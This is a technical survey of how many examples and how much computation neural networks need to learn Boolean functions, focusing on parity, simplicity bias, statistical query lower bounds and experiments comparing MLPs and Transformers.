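*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives the standard bounds in terms of the VC dimension d. Any learner needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples in the worst case, and any learner that fits all its examples needs at most on the order of (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε. Steve Hanneke's *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) gives an algorithm that matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. The lower bound grows with d because the function can take any values on a shattered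 set, so the labels of some points in the set carry no information about the labels of the others.

A network's capacity, measured by its VC dimension, grows with its number of weights W. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) gives the largest VC dimension for networks of threshold units as on the order of W log W. For ReLU networks with L layers, it is about W × L × log W, unless the network is extremely deep for its size.

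Their lower bound uses a network that stores labels in the binary digits of its weights. For example, 100 weights with 100 digits each hold 10,000 labels. The first layer selects one of these weights, and the later layers extract its digits one at a time until they reach the input's label. By their formula, such a network needs only 3,302 weights and constants to produce any labelling of 10,000 inputs. It also needs about 500 layers and extremely precise weights, which ordinary training would be very unlikely to find.

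Capacity bounds are pessimistic partly because they count every function that some setting of the weights can produce, however unlikely training is to reach it. They also allow for the worst rule in the class and the worst distribution of inputs. An MLP with 15 inputs and hidden layers of 200 and 100 units has 23,401 weights and constants. If that number is a rough estimate of d, then d/ε for 10% error is about 234,000 examples. The whole truth table has only 32,768 rows, so the bound guarantees nothing useful.

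### Measurements from 1987 to 1990

Researchers were already asking in the 1980s whether trained networks needed as many examples as theory suggested. *Large Automatic Learning, Rule Extraction, and Generalization* (Denker, Schwartz and colleagues, 1987) defined memorisation, generalisation and rule extraction, and proposed a way to measure how much information a task contains and how efficiently a network extracts it. They argued that networks with more resources than a task requires do not settle on the simple, symmetric solutions that people seem to prefer. Even if a network starts from such a solution, further training usually does not keep it there after a disturbance. Their remedy was to build a preference for certain symmetries into the network.

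A year later, Ahmad and Tesauro, in *Scaling and Generalization in Neural Networks*, measured learning curves for the majority function. They used networks without hidden layers, which can compute this function. With 25 inputs, the error fell exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 for every 100 extra examples. The number of examples needed for a given accuracy grew in proportion to the number of inputs. Coding false as −1 instead of 0 improved accuracy on new examples by 5 to 10%, possibly because an input of 0 leaves its weight unchanged during training.

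The choice of examples also mattered. "At least 12 of 25" and "at least 13 of 25" differ only on rows with exactly 12 true inputs, so a network can't learn which is correct from a training set without such rows. Ahmad and Tesauro trained some networks only on borderline examples, where the number of true inputs is just above or below half. Three borderline examples per input, or 75 for 25 inputs, were always enough for a perfect score on the test set. About 31% of random rows are borderline, so it takes about 240 random examples to collect 75 borderline ones.

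In 1990, Cohn and Tesauro extended these tests in *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?* The error on majority with 50 inputs again fell exponentially with the number of training examples, m. When they replaced the true/false inputs with numbers between 0 and 1, it fell only in proportion to 1/m, as in the VC bound. They found the same contrast on a harder task that combined majority with XOR and needed hidden units, though they were more cautious about the exponential fit there. All the error curves lay below the theoretical bounds.

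A gap in error between the correct function and all the others might explain the exponential curves. Every wrong parity, for example, errs on half the rows, so the chance that it fits all the examples halves with each new one. A wrong threshold on real numbers can have an arbitrarily small error rate, which makes the last errors slow to remove. But Cohn and Tesauro found no such gap in their preliminary results for majority, so they left the curves unexplained. They also discarded runs that failed to fit the training examples, about 13% of those on the majority-XOR task, so their curves show only how well networks predict once training has succeeded.

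### Large networks after 2016

These early networks were tiny, and the results did not show whether a network with far more weights than examples could learn anything general. Ben-David and colleagues cite a 2016 finding by Chiyuan Zhang and others that deep networks can fit their training data almost perfectly even when the labels are random. A VC bound guarantees nothing for a network with that much capacity at that number of examples. Yet similar networks trained on real labels often predict new cases well, so their capacity cannot explain how many examples they need. The explanation has to involve which functions training tends to produce among those that fit the data.

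Denker and Wittner's counting argument still holds, because it averages over all functions. A preference for certain functions improves predictions when the true rule is one of them and worsens predictions otherwise. But the advice to keep networks small has changed, because a network that can represent a function may be unlikely to learn it.

In *Understanding Boolean Function Learnability on Deep Neural Networks*, Tavares, Avelar and colleagues (2020) trained MLPs with hidden layers of 200 and 100 units to recognise valid solutions to problems written as logical formulas, such as colouring a graph so that neighbouring points have different colours. Each training set had about 500 valid solutions, where enough were available, plus random assignments that break the rules. For a graph with 30 points and three colours, the standard encoding has 90 inputs, so the network has 38,401 weights and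 constants. The rough VC estimate for 10% error is about 384,000 examples, but average accuracy was close to 100% with these training sets.

However, the test was easier than it looks. In that encoding, a valid colouring has exactly 30 true inputs, while a random assignment has 45 on average, so counting the true inputs is enough to separate most cases. A colouring with one mistake would almost never appear among the random assignments. The results show that these networks need far fewer examples than their capacity suggests, but they don't show that the networks learned the formulas on the whole truth table.

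### Enough information and successful training

Any method needs at least enough examples to determine the rule, and a particular training method may need many more. On the random rules with eight relevant inputs, ordinary MLPs averaged 72.7% accuracy from the same 1,000 examples that make about 99% possible. *Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (Elser and Lal, 2026) estimates that slightly more than 128 examples determine certain random circuits, but gradient descent showed no sign of fully learning them even from 512. For sparse parity, Edelman and colleagues show that a wider network can sometimes make up for a smaller training set, a tradeoff that does not appear in the counting argument.

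An extra correct example can never hurt a learner that keeps a list of candidate rules, because it can only remove wrong ones. If this learner knows that the rule is a parity of some of 32 inputs, 39 random examples are enough to identify it with 99% certainty. For a network, each extra example also adds a constraint that the weights must satisfy. Tesauro, in *Scaling Relationships in Back-Propagation Learning*, trained networks on the parity of 32 inputs and found that the time needed to fit the training set grew with its size, then diverged at a critical size.

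## Why an oversized network need not memorise

Large networks often predict new inputs well even when they have enough capacity to memorise their training examples. The leading explanation is simplicity bias, a tendency to learn simple functions. This bias helps only if the true rule is also simple, and parity is simple in some senses but not in others.

### Random weights and random functions

A network with random weights computes some Boolean function. The probability that it computes a particular function f is called the prior probability of f, or P(f), because it describes the network before training.

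Random weights make some functions more likely than others, even in a single threshold unit. Suppose the unit outputs true when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above 0, where each input is 0 or 1 and the weights are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on 0. A quarter of the time both weights are negative, and the unit always outputs false. Another quarter of the time both are positive, and it computes OR. When the signs differ, the function depends on which weight is larger in size. The unit then computes x₁, x₂, "x₁ and not x₂" or "x₂ and not x₁", each with an overall probability of 1/8. The other ten logical functions of two inputs never occur.

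In larger networks, one form of this bias is towards low-entropy functions, which are true on nearly all rows or almost none. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* proves that in extremely wide networks, this bias gets stronger with each added ReLU layer. But entropy is only a crude measure of simplicity, because a function that copies one input has the same entropy as parity, since both are true on half the rows.

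### Seven inputs and 128 rows

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, measured the effect of simplicity bias on functions of seven inputs. A truth table for seven inputs has 128 rows, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) such functions. Their fully connected networks had 10 layers of width 40, with more than 13,000 weights and constants, which is provably enough to compute any of these functions. They trained each network on 64 rows until it got them all right, then tested it on the other 64.

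There are 2⁶⁴ functions (about 2 × 10¹⁹) that fit the training rows, one for each way of filling in the missing rows. A learner that picks one of these functions at random does no better than chance on the test. The trained networks did much better, provided the target function was simple.

Mingard and colleagues measured each function's complexity by writing its outputs as a string of 128 digits and estimating how far the string could be compressed, using a measure related to the methods behind ZIP files. They then set the network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function each setting produced. The upper limit on a function's probability fell exponentially as its complexity increased.

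Some property other than the bias could still be responsible for the networks' good predictions. To test this, Mingard and colleagues needed to weaken the bias. In ReLU networks, the scale of the random weights hardly affects it, so they used tanh, an S-shaped activation function. When the initial weights had a standard deviation of 1, the tanh networks had about the same bias as ReLU networks. Raising it to 8 made the output respond more erratically to small changes in the input and weakened the bias.

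The networks with the weaker bias also fitted all 64 training rows, but they made significantly more errors on simple targets. Over 1,000 random starts for each target, they typically learned functions more complex than the target, while the networks with the stronger bias most often learned functions simpler than the target. Both kinds of network did poorly on very complex targets.

The weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but it still failed because complex functions are so numerous. There are about 2ᴷ functions of complexity K, so if each has a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, every level of complexity has about the same total probability. Mingard and colleagues found roughly this balance in the networks with the stronger bias. If each function's probability fell only as 2^(−K/2), each level of complexity would be 1,024 times as likely as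 the level 20 bits below it, and nearly all random networks would compute complex functions.

Another test limited the complexity of the functions that a learner could output. With 100 training rows, the random learner's error grew in proportion to this limit, as the bounds for lists of candidates predict. The error of the networks with the stronger bias hardly changed once the limit exceeded the target's complexity. Their bias served the purpose for which Denker and Wittner had wanted engineers to keep networks small.

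The initial weights also affect the path that training takes, so the drop in accuracy alone does not prove that the prior was responsible. Mingard and colleagues provide better evidence with a prediction that leaves out gradient descent. They multiplied the prior by the chance of fitting the training examples, using the most accurate functions at each level of complexity, and the result matched the main trends in what the trained networks learned. In these experiments, gradient descent behaved much like drawing random weights until some fitted the examples. They allow that gradient descent can add useful biases of its own, especially in larger systems.

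Denker and Wittner's averaging argument implies that simplicity bias cannot help with every target. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) accepts that networks have this bias, but argues that it is a restrictive assumption without strict justification, like the assumptions behind any other learning method. Mingard and colleagues justify it empirically, arguing that networks do well on so many scientific problems that their bias must match something about the natural world. That is a reason to expect success on rules with simple patterns, but not on an arbitrary table of exceptions, such as a tax code might contain.

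### Why small solutions take up so much room

One reason simple functions are likely is that a large network can compute them in many ways. Suppose a network has five inputs and one hidden layer of ten ReLU units, and every weight and constant is −1, 0 or 1. Two hidden units are enough to compute the XOR of two of the inputs. If the other eight have outgoing weights of 0, their five incoming weights and one constant can take any of the three values without affecting the output. That gives 3⁴⁸, or about 8 × 10²², settings that compute the same XOR. A function that needs all ten units leaves no unit unused, and reordering the units gives at most about 3.6 million versions of each solution.

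*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) cites a more general 2024 result by Gon Buzaglo and colleagues, who proved that functions computed by narrow networks take up a disproportionate share of wide networks' weight settings. Their main proof requires weights from a fixed list of values, as in the XOR example, because a random weight is never exactly 0 if it can be any real number.

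Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, removed this restriction. Their imaginary learner picks weights uniformly at random, within fixed limits, from all the settings that fit the examples. Suppose that a small ReLU network of width w and depth d computes the true rule closely enough. Its weights can all shift slightly without changing the outputs much, so copies of it fill a region of the large network's settings. Madhow and Wang proved that for a large network of width W and depth D trained on n examples, the error is at most about

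(w × d × W × D) / n,

leaving out constants and logarithms. A capacity bound for the same network would have roughly W² × D² in place of the top line. If the large network is 1,000 units wide and 10 layers deep, and the small one is 20 wide and 2 deep, the new bound calls for 250 times fewer examples.

The random learner can therefore predict well without favouring simple functions, because most weight settings already produce simple functions. But the guarantee weakens as the network grows, and it is too loose for the seven-input experiments, where W × D is already 400 and the networks had only 64 examples. Nobody could run this learner on a large network either, because random weights almost never fit the data.

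Madhow and Wang also proved that a network can memorise some examples without ruining its predictions on the rest. A small network can fit a few corrupted labels by adding narrow spikes to the true rule, which leaves its output on most other inputs unchanged. The upper bound on the error grows with the share of corrupted labels multiplied by the network's width, so for a network 1,000 units wide the bound is informative only if well under one label in 1,000 is wrong.

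### The shortest network that fits the data

Another approach is to look for the simplest network directly. Chatterjee and Sudijono define a network's description length as the number of symbols in the shortest text that specifies its weights. The text can abbreviate repetitions, so a block of layers that repeats a million times costs little more than a single block. Their theorem concerns the network with the shortest description among all those that fit the examples. Suppose that a program of L statements with V variables produced the labels, and that no value in it exceeds B. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortest network has an error rate of at most ε if the number of examples is

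n = (c × L³ × V² × ln B + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where c is a fixed constant.

The proof works by elimination. Only a limited number of networks have descriptions within a given length. If that length is enough for a network built from the true program, the shortest network that fits the data is also among them. With enough examples, it is unlikely that any of these networks fits them all but is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs.

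Their program for testing whether a number is prime has 11 statements and nine variables, with values up to N² for inputs up to N. For N equal to a billion, L³ × V² × ln B is about 4.5 million. An error rate of 1% would then take 450 million examples even if c were 1, nearly half of all the inputs. By comparison, always answering "not prime" gives an error rate of about 5%. The theorem is more impressive for larger numbers, because the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of N. For inputs up to 10¹⁰⁰, the same formula gives about 50 billion examples for an error rate of 0.1%, a negligible share of the inputs.

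No one has proved that ordinary training finds such networks. The only method Chatterjee and Sudijono offer for finding them is brute-force search, and they state that their theorem does not cover gradient-based training. Their search can also change the network's layout, whereas ordinary training starts with a fixed one. Mingard and colleagues' experiments are encouraging, but they measured the complexity of the truth table rather than of the weights. A trained network can compute a simple function with weights that have a very long description, because the weights started as random numbers and usually keep much of that randomness.

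### Parity and the meanings of "simple"

Networks do not learn parity easily, even though it has a short description and a small network can compute it. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists several other definitions of a simple feature from earlier research, including a decision boundary with few linear pieces, low frequency, and being learnable by a model with few weights. Paren expects these measures to usually agree, except on carefully constructed functions, and parity is one of the exceptions.

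*Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses sensitivity, the average number of inputs that would each change the answer if flipped alone. For the AND of two inputs, each input matters only when the other is true, which is half the time, so the sensitivity is ½ + ½ = 1. Sensitivity also equals the average size of the parities in the function's Fourier expansion, weighted by their squared coefficients. Four functions of seven inputs show how the measures differ.

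| Function of seven inputs | Short description? | Fourier degree | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of one input | yes | 1 | 1 |
| AND of all seven | yes | 7 | 0.11 |
| Majority of all seven | yes | 7 | 2.19 |
| Parity of all seven | yes | 7 | 7 |
| Random truth table | almost never | usually 7 | about 3.5 |

Parity is much simpler than a random truth table by description length but twice as complex by sensitivity, and no function of seven inputs is more sensitive. Degree alone does not distinguish parity from AND, because it ignores the weight of the highest-degree term.

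How easily gradient descent learns a function seems to depend more on the function's Fourier measures than on its description length. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) reports that certain networks tend to learn the terms of the Fourier expansion in order of degree, starting with single inputs. This order helps with majority, which has most of its weight on single inputs, but not with parity, which has only one term. The tendency is not universal, and the paper leaves open when it occurs.

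Measuring complexity by the length of the shortest DNF formula leads to a similar conclusion. Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025), in *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, studied two-layer networks with discrete weights that correspond one-to-one to DNF formulas. In DNF, the AND of seven inputs needs one AND term, while their parity needs 64, the most for any function of seven inputs. These networks learned by a random search procedure instead of gradient descent, so the match with DNF does not carry over directly to ordinary MLPs.

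The exponential limit on P(f) means that complex functions must be rare, but parity shows that a function with a short description can also be rare. Defining "simple" as "easy for networks to learn" would make simplicity bias true by definition and would not explain why parity is hard to learn.

### MLPs and Transformers on parity

MLPs can still learn parities of moderate size without seeing the whole truth table. Paren trained them on inputs of d bits, each labelled with the parity of a randomly chosen half of the bits. The MLP had three layers of weights and a hidden width of 320, or roughly 110,000 weights and constants. With 8,000 examples and 10,000 training steps, it reliably learned parities up to d = 16, and with 80,000 examples up to d = 22. The truth table for 22 bits has about 4.2 million rows, so 80,000 examples cover at most 2% of it.

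These networks had learned the rule and not just stored the examples, because a stored table would do no better than chance on the unseen rows. But they used far more examples than are needed in principle, since 21 random examples are enough to identify, with 99% certainty, which eight of 16 inputs determine the parity.

Paren compared the MLP with a Transformer, the type of network used in language models, which treats the input as a sequence and learns which positions to combine. The Transformer also learned parities up to d = 16 from 8,000 examples. But with training fixed at 10,000 steps, adding examples eventually made it worse. With new examples at every step, it failed above d = 10. Judging by its accuracy, it failed in two different ways on parities with d = 18.

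| Training examples | Training accuracy, 10,000 steps | Test accuracy, 10,000 steps | Training accuracy, steps scaled to data | Test accuracy, steps scaled to data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

With 2,400 examples and 10,000 steps, the Transformer memorised nearly all the examples and learned almost nothing about the rule. With 80,000 examples, it could not fit the training set in the same number of steps. When Paren scaled the number of steps so that the Transformer saw each example about 320 times, 80,000 examples were enough for a perfect score. The extra data had slowed training, but the rule was still learnable.

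When some training labels were wrong, the comparison usually reversed, and the Transformer did better than the MLP. Paren made between 10% and 40% of the training labels disagree with the parity, then tested the models on correct labels. The MLP often memorised the wrong labels and did badly on the test, while the Transformer was more likely to learn the parity despite the noise. The exception was long parities with little noise, where the MLP kept its advantage. More data widened the gap in both cases.

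Paren does not present the experiments as a head-to-head evaluation, and the two models were not equally matched. At the same width setting, the Transformer had about 35 times as many weights as the MLP. It also trained with weight decay, which shrinks the weights, and dropout, which randomly switches off units. The MLP had neither, and its learning rate was three times as high. Weight decay and dropout both discourage memorising, so they may account for some of the Transformer's resistance to noise. The Transformer's trouble with long parities is harder to attribute to its size, since an MLP with about 2,000 weights learned parities of up to 18 bits from a constant supply of new examples, while a Transformer with about 40,000 weights struggled with eight bits.

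In another test, five short parities of the input bits each matched the label 60% of the time, and one longer parity always matched it. Both models fitted about 99.9% of the 8,000 training examples. But in most versions of the test, neither learned to use the longer parity properly when it involved ten or more bits. They could reach the same training accuracy by combining the short parities with memorised exceptions.

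The theorems above all assume weights that already fit the examples. Gradient descent must first find such weights, and when the target is the parity of many inputs, the loss has almost no slope at the start. A learner that sampled at random from the weights that fit would avoid this problem, so gradient descent and random sampling can give different results on parity.

### Noise in the inputs

A preference for simple functions can also prevent a network from learning the right rule. Peters and colleagues flipped random input bits in the training data but kept the labels of the original inputs. They compared Transformers with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), an older type of network that processes a sequence one step at a time, and did not test MLPs.

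At modest noise levels, the typical Transformer out of 300 runs did better than the best LSTM at learning the majority vote of three or five relevant inputs out of 20 to 50. Transformers also learned the parity of four inputs out of 20 more often than LSTMs did. But parity and majority with an odd number of inputs are special because the best possible predictor from noisy inputs is the original function itself.

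With most other functions, noise makes a simpler predictor more accurate. For example, if each input to a five-input AND flips with probability 15%, then when all five noisy bits are true, the chance that all five originals were true is 0.85⁵, or about 44%. The best prediction is therefore "false" even on that row. A network that predicts as well as the noisy data allow will always answer "false", which is wrong on the one clean row where the AND is true.

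Peters and colleagues trained Transformers on 3,200 random juntas with five to eight relevant inputs. The Transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy data but usually failed to learn the original function. The noisy data may have favoured a different function, so they also built a case where the original and a much less sensitive function were almost equally accurate on noisy inputs. The Transformers still learned the less sensitive one, whereas LSTMs memorised the training data.

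Rewarding sensitivity in the training objective let the Transformers learn the original function. This worked only when the strength of the reward was within a narrow range, and it generally failed when the simpler function was much more accurate on the noisy data.

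## What it costs gradient descent to find the rule

Premise 3 is that training finds suitable weights with a feasible amount of computation. Parity tests this premise separately, because a small network can compute it and 21 random examples determine which three of 50 inputs matter. Simple algebra finds those three inputs in a fraction of a second, but gradient descent relies on averages over examples, and the computation it needs rises steeply with the number of relevant inputs.

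### Why a partly right guess gives no signal

Two different parities agree on exactly half of all rows, however many inputs they share. Suppose the rule is x₁x₂x₃, with true as −1 and false as +1, and a learner guesses x₁x₂x₄. The product of the two is +1 where they agree and −1 where they differ. The shared inputs cancel, leaving x₃x₄, which is +1 on exactly half the rows.

Every wrong guess leaves at least one input over in this way, so any two different parities are uncorrelated. With 50 inputs, all 19,599 wrong sets of three score 50%, and a learner that tests one set at a time must try half of them on average.

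Going from three relevant inputs to six takes only a few more examples, but it multiplies the number of candidates by about 811. If the search takes a minute for three inputs and its time grows in proportion to the number of candidates, it takes more than 13 hours for six.

### The statistical query lower bound

Gradient descent mostly doesn't avoid this problem, even though it adjusts many weights at once instead of testing whole guesses. Michael Kearns's statistical query model (1998) shows why. In this model, the learner receives only averages, never individual examples. For each query, it chooses a quantity between −1 and 1 that depends on the input and its label, and receives the average of that quantity over all inputs, with an error of up to a tolerance τ.

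*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) outlines how a lower bound follows. Only the part of the quantity that depends on the label gives information about the rule, and it has the form label × h(x) for some function h. If the rule is the parity of a set S, the average of this product is h's Fourier coefficient on S. The squares of h's coefficients add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities can have a coefficient larger than τ in magnitude, and 0 is an acceptable answer for all the others.

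An answer of 0 therefore eliminates at most 1/τ² candidates. If the learner gets this answer to all of its T queries, it can only be sure of the rule when

T / τ² ≥ number of candidates − 1.

With a tolerance of 0.1, each query eliminates at most 100 parities. For 50 inputs, this gives the following minimums.

| Relevant inputs | Candidates | Minimum queries at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19,600 | 196 |
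| 6 | 15,890,700 | 158,907 |
| 10 | about 10 billion | about 103 million |
| 25 | about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | about 1.3 trillion |

Gradient descent fits the statistical query model because each weight's update is an average over examples. With squared error, the labels affect the update only through the average of the label times the rate at which the network's output changes with that weight. An average over m random examples is typically off by about 1/√m, so 100 examples give a tolerance of about 0.1, and 10,000 give about 0.01. Each training step amounts to one query per weight.

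The proof does not match SGD exactly, because it allows the worst possible errors in the answers, while the errors from a random batch are random. But Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, cite a 2021 result by Emmanuel Abbe and others that extends such limits to SGD, under conditions on gradient precision and batch size.

### Gaussian elimination

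A learner that can use individual examples exactly has a much faster method. Let true be 1 and false be 0, and use arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. Let sᵢ be 1 if input i is relevant and 0 if it is not. An example's label is then the sum of sᵢ over its true inputs, so each example gives a linear equation in the sᵢ. Three examples are enough to solve this three-input case.

| Inputs | Label | Equation |
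|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | s₁ + s₂ = 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | s₂ + s₃ = 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0 |

Adding the first and third equations gives s₃ = 1. The second then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the rule is the parity of inputs 1 and 3.

Gaussian elimination does the same thing systematically for any number of inputs. It needs about one example per input, plus a few extra because some random equations are redundant. With 50 inputs, 60 random examples are enough more than 99.9% of the time. Solving the equations takes on the order of 50³, or 125,000, elementary steps, whether the rule depends on three inputs or 25.

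Parity therefore takes few examples and little computation to learn with a method designed for it. This counts against the argument from size, that a general method makes special ones unnecessary. But Gaussian elimination only works if the rule is a parity, and it breaks down when labels are wrong. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, all 60 are correct only about 0.2% of the time, and a single wrong label usually makes the answer wrong.

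No fast method is known when the labels are noisy. Barak and colleagues report a common belief that the number of steps needed to find k relevant inputs among n then grows as n to a power proportional to k, and several cryptographic schemes depend on this being true. In their experiments and their theory, gradient descent still works with a fixed share of wrong labels, so it is at a large disadvantage only when the labels are clean.

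### Training on small parities

In 2022, Barak and colleagues tested how close ordinary training comes to the statistical query limit. They used 10, 20 or 30 inputs, of which two, three or four were relevant. The main sweep covered 15 network designs, including MLPs with a hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 ReLU units. Batch sizes ranged from 1 to 1,024, and every step used new random examples.

Every combination succeeded within 100,000 steps. The number of steps grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k, the same form as the lower bound. A blind search through weight settings would take a number of steps exponential in n. Having few relevant inputs therefore made the rule faster to learn, although nothing in the networks' design favoured such rules.

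The criterion for success was lenient, since a combination passed if at least five of 25 runs at the best of four learning rates reached 100% accuracy on 8,192 test examples. The problems were also small. There are only 27,405 possible parities of four inputs out of 30, so a program that checked them one by one against 22 random examples would usually find the rule in fewer than 100,000 checks. The power of n got worse as n grew, so the results cannot simply be extrapolated.

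With three relevant inputs out of 50, accuracy typically stayed near 50% for most of training and then rose quickly to 100%. Someone watching only the accuracy could easily have stopped a run shortly before it succeeded.

Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject the idea that SGD wanders at random until it happens to find the relevant inputs. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, so some runs should finish very early, but in a million runs, none finished far ahead of the typical time. How long a run took also depended mostly on the starting weights and much less on which random examples it was trained on.

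### Progress during the plateau

The networks were in fact making progress all along. Barak and colleagues explain it with a single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1, trained to make its output agree with the label. For each input i, the average update to its weight is proportional to the average of

label × xᵢ × (1 if the sum of the inputs is at least 0, otherwise 0).

Multiplying the label by xᵢ gives a parity of k − 1 inputs if input i is relevant, because xᵢ cancels, and a parity of k + 1 inputs if it is irrelevant. The last factor is essentially the majority function, so the update depends on how strongly majority correlates with the smaller parity for relevant inputs and with the larger one for irrelevant inputs. These two correlations differ, and the difference is called a Fourier gap.

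When a unit is trained on the parity of two inputs out of five, the average update before multiplying by the learning rate is 3/16 for each relevant weight and −1/16 for each irrelevant one. The relevant weights increase and the others decrease, even though the unit cannot compute parity and its accuracy does not reflect the change.

The gap shrinks sharply as the number of relevant inputs grows. With two relevant inputs out of 51, it is about 0.055, and a learner needs on the order of 330 examples to distinguish it from random variation. With four, the gap is about 0.001, and the learner needs close to 900,000 examples. For k relevant inputs out of n, the number of examples needed grows as nᵏ⁻¹.

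Barak and colleagues turned this into a proof for MLPs with one hidden layer when k is even and n is odd. The width depends on k but hardly on n, while each batch needs roughly nᵏ examples. The proof requires starting weights of +1 or −1. The experiments also worked with smaller batches and ordinary random weights, which the theory does not yet explain.

A second proof explains the sudden drop in error. It concerns a simpler network that splits the inputs into k groups, each containing one relevant input, then takes a weighted sum of each group and multiplies the sums together. The relevant weight in each sum grows at a rate equal to the product of the relevant weights in the others. With three sums and equal relevant weights w, the rate is w², so growing from 1 to 10 takes ten times as long as growing from 10 to 100. The irrelevant weights do not grow on average, but there are many of them,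 so they obscure the relevant ones until late in training.

In MLPs, the progress is visible in the weights. While the error stayed flat, the largest change in any weight from its starting value increased steadily, but not in the same way when the labels were pure noise.

### Data, width, steps and luck

Edelman and colleagues restated the statistical query bound as a tradeoff among four resources. Let r be the number of weights, T the number of steps, τ the error in the gradients and δ the probability of success. They proved that if

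r × T / (τ² × δ) ≤ ½ × number of candidates,

then for at least one parity, training has at least a 1 − δ chance of never using any information about the rule. The proof again allows worst-case errors up to τ. Since an error of τ takes about 1/τ² examples, the chance of success on the hardest parity is at most about

2 × weights × steps × examples / candidates.

There are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible parities of ten inputs chosen from 1,000. A network with a billion weights, trained for a million steps on ten million examples, would have at most about an 8% chance of learning the hardest of them. Gaussian elimination would need about 1,010 clean examples and on the order of a billion elementary steps.

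On small problems, the bound rules out very little. For example, Paren's MLPs learned the parity of 11 inputs out of 22. There are 705,432 possible sets of 11 inputs, while the number of weights multiplied by the number of training steps is more than a billion. Training can also take far more than the minimum the bound sets.

The formula suggests that a larger network could make up for fewer examples. Edelman and colleagues proved that it can if the starting weights are specially chosen, with s weights of 1 in each hidden unit and the rest at 0. A unit is lucky if the s inputs with weight 1 include all k relevant ones. Learning then only has to pick out k inputs from s instead of n, so the unit's Fourier gap is larger and can be detected with fewer examples.

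Suppose that four of 50 inputs are relevant. With s = 25, about one hidden unit in 18 is lucky, and the number of examples needed to detect its gap scales as s³, which is 15,625. Reducing s to 11 lowers s³ to 1,331, but only about one unit in 700 is then lucky. The network needs to be about 38 times as wide to have the same chance of a lucky unit, but it needs only about a twelfth as many examples to detect the gap. These figures leave out constants and the other factors in the theorem.

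They then ran about 200,000 training runs on sparse parity, with 10 to 100,000 hidden units and 100 to a million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often and needed fewer examples and training steps. Capacity bounds suggest the opposite, since wider networks can also memorise more. Starting each hidden unit with two nonzero weights worked best in their smaller tests.

With narrower networks, the chance of success sometimes fell and training took longer as the number of examples increased. This effect disappeared at larger widths. It resembles the slowdown that Tesauro had found on the parity of 32 inputs.

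Width helps much less when new examples are plentiful. Barak and colleagues trained networks of different widths to compute the parity of three inputs out of 40, with new examples at every step, and found that beyond a certain width, wider networks learned no faster. The relevant weights have to grow gradually, one step after another, and adding units does not replace those steps.

### A single fixed parity

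The statistical query bound depends on the number of candidate parities. There is only one parity of all 50 inputs, so the bound places no limit on learning it, and a method could succeed by always answering with that parity. In practice, however, learning the parity of all inputs by gradient descent is no easier than learning the parity of half of them.

Shoshani and Shamir proved that standard training of a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units makes almost no progress on learning the parity of any fixed, large enough set S of inputs. Their loss is minus the average of output × label, which is 0 for a network that always outputs 0 and −1 for one that computes the parity. After training, the loss is still within e^(−|S|/18) of 0 with very high probability, unless the number of steps or some other quantity is exponentially large in |S|.

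The proof again relies on Fourier coefficients. A hidden unit with random weights computes something like a weighted majority vote of its inputs, and the size of its gradient depends on how strongly this vote correlates with the parity. Shoshani and Shamir showed that the square of this correlation, averaged over random weights, is less than 6e^(−|S|/4). For |S| = 100 relevant inputs, the correlation is typically below 0.00001, and detecting it would take on the order of 12 billion examples. If all the weights are equal and every input is relevant, the correlation can be much larger, around 1/√|S|, or 0.1 for 100 inputs.

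This also explains why Barak and colleagues could prove success where Shoshani and Shamir prove failure. The proof of success uses starting weights of equal size, which give much larger gradients. Barak and colleagues' experiments had at most four relevant inputs, and a quantity that shrinks exponentially with |S| is not yet small when |S| is 4.

The theorem depends on several assumptions.

- The inputs are uniformly random, and the gradient is an exact average over all of them.
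- The starting weights come from a bell curve, and each step adds random noise with the same spread.
- The loss is linear. For squared error, the proof only covers a single ReLU unit.

The theorem does not cover ordinary SGD, which uses random batches, though Shoshani and Shamir conjecture that parity is hard for it too with a very wide range of networks. The constants are also so large that, with 2,000 inputs, 1,000 hidden units, 10,000 steps and a noise spread of 0.01, the theorem applies only if at least 1,161 inputs are relevant. Training fails in practice on much shorter parities, so the theorem describes how the difficulty grows better than it predicts the length at which training starts to fail.

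Any proof that SGD cannot learn parities has to restrict the network, because Abbe and Colin Sandon designed networks that SGD can train to learn any parity. They chose a layout and starting weights that make the network run a general-purpose computer program, including Gaussian elimination. This doesn't support the argument from size, because they put the algorithm into the network before training.

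### Width needed only for the search

A network may need more units to learn a rule than to compute it, even for XOR. In one informal test with S-shaped units, networks with two hidden units could represent XOR, but after training they most often got only three of the four rows of the truth table right. Adding a third hidden unit made training much easier. In about 70% of 20 runs with three hidden units, one unit could be deleted after training without changing any answer.

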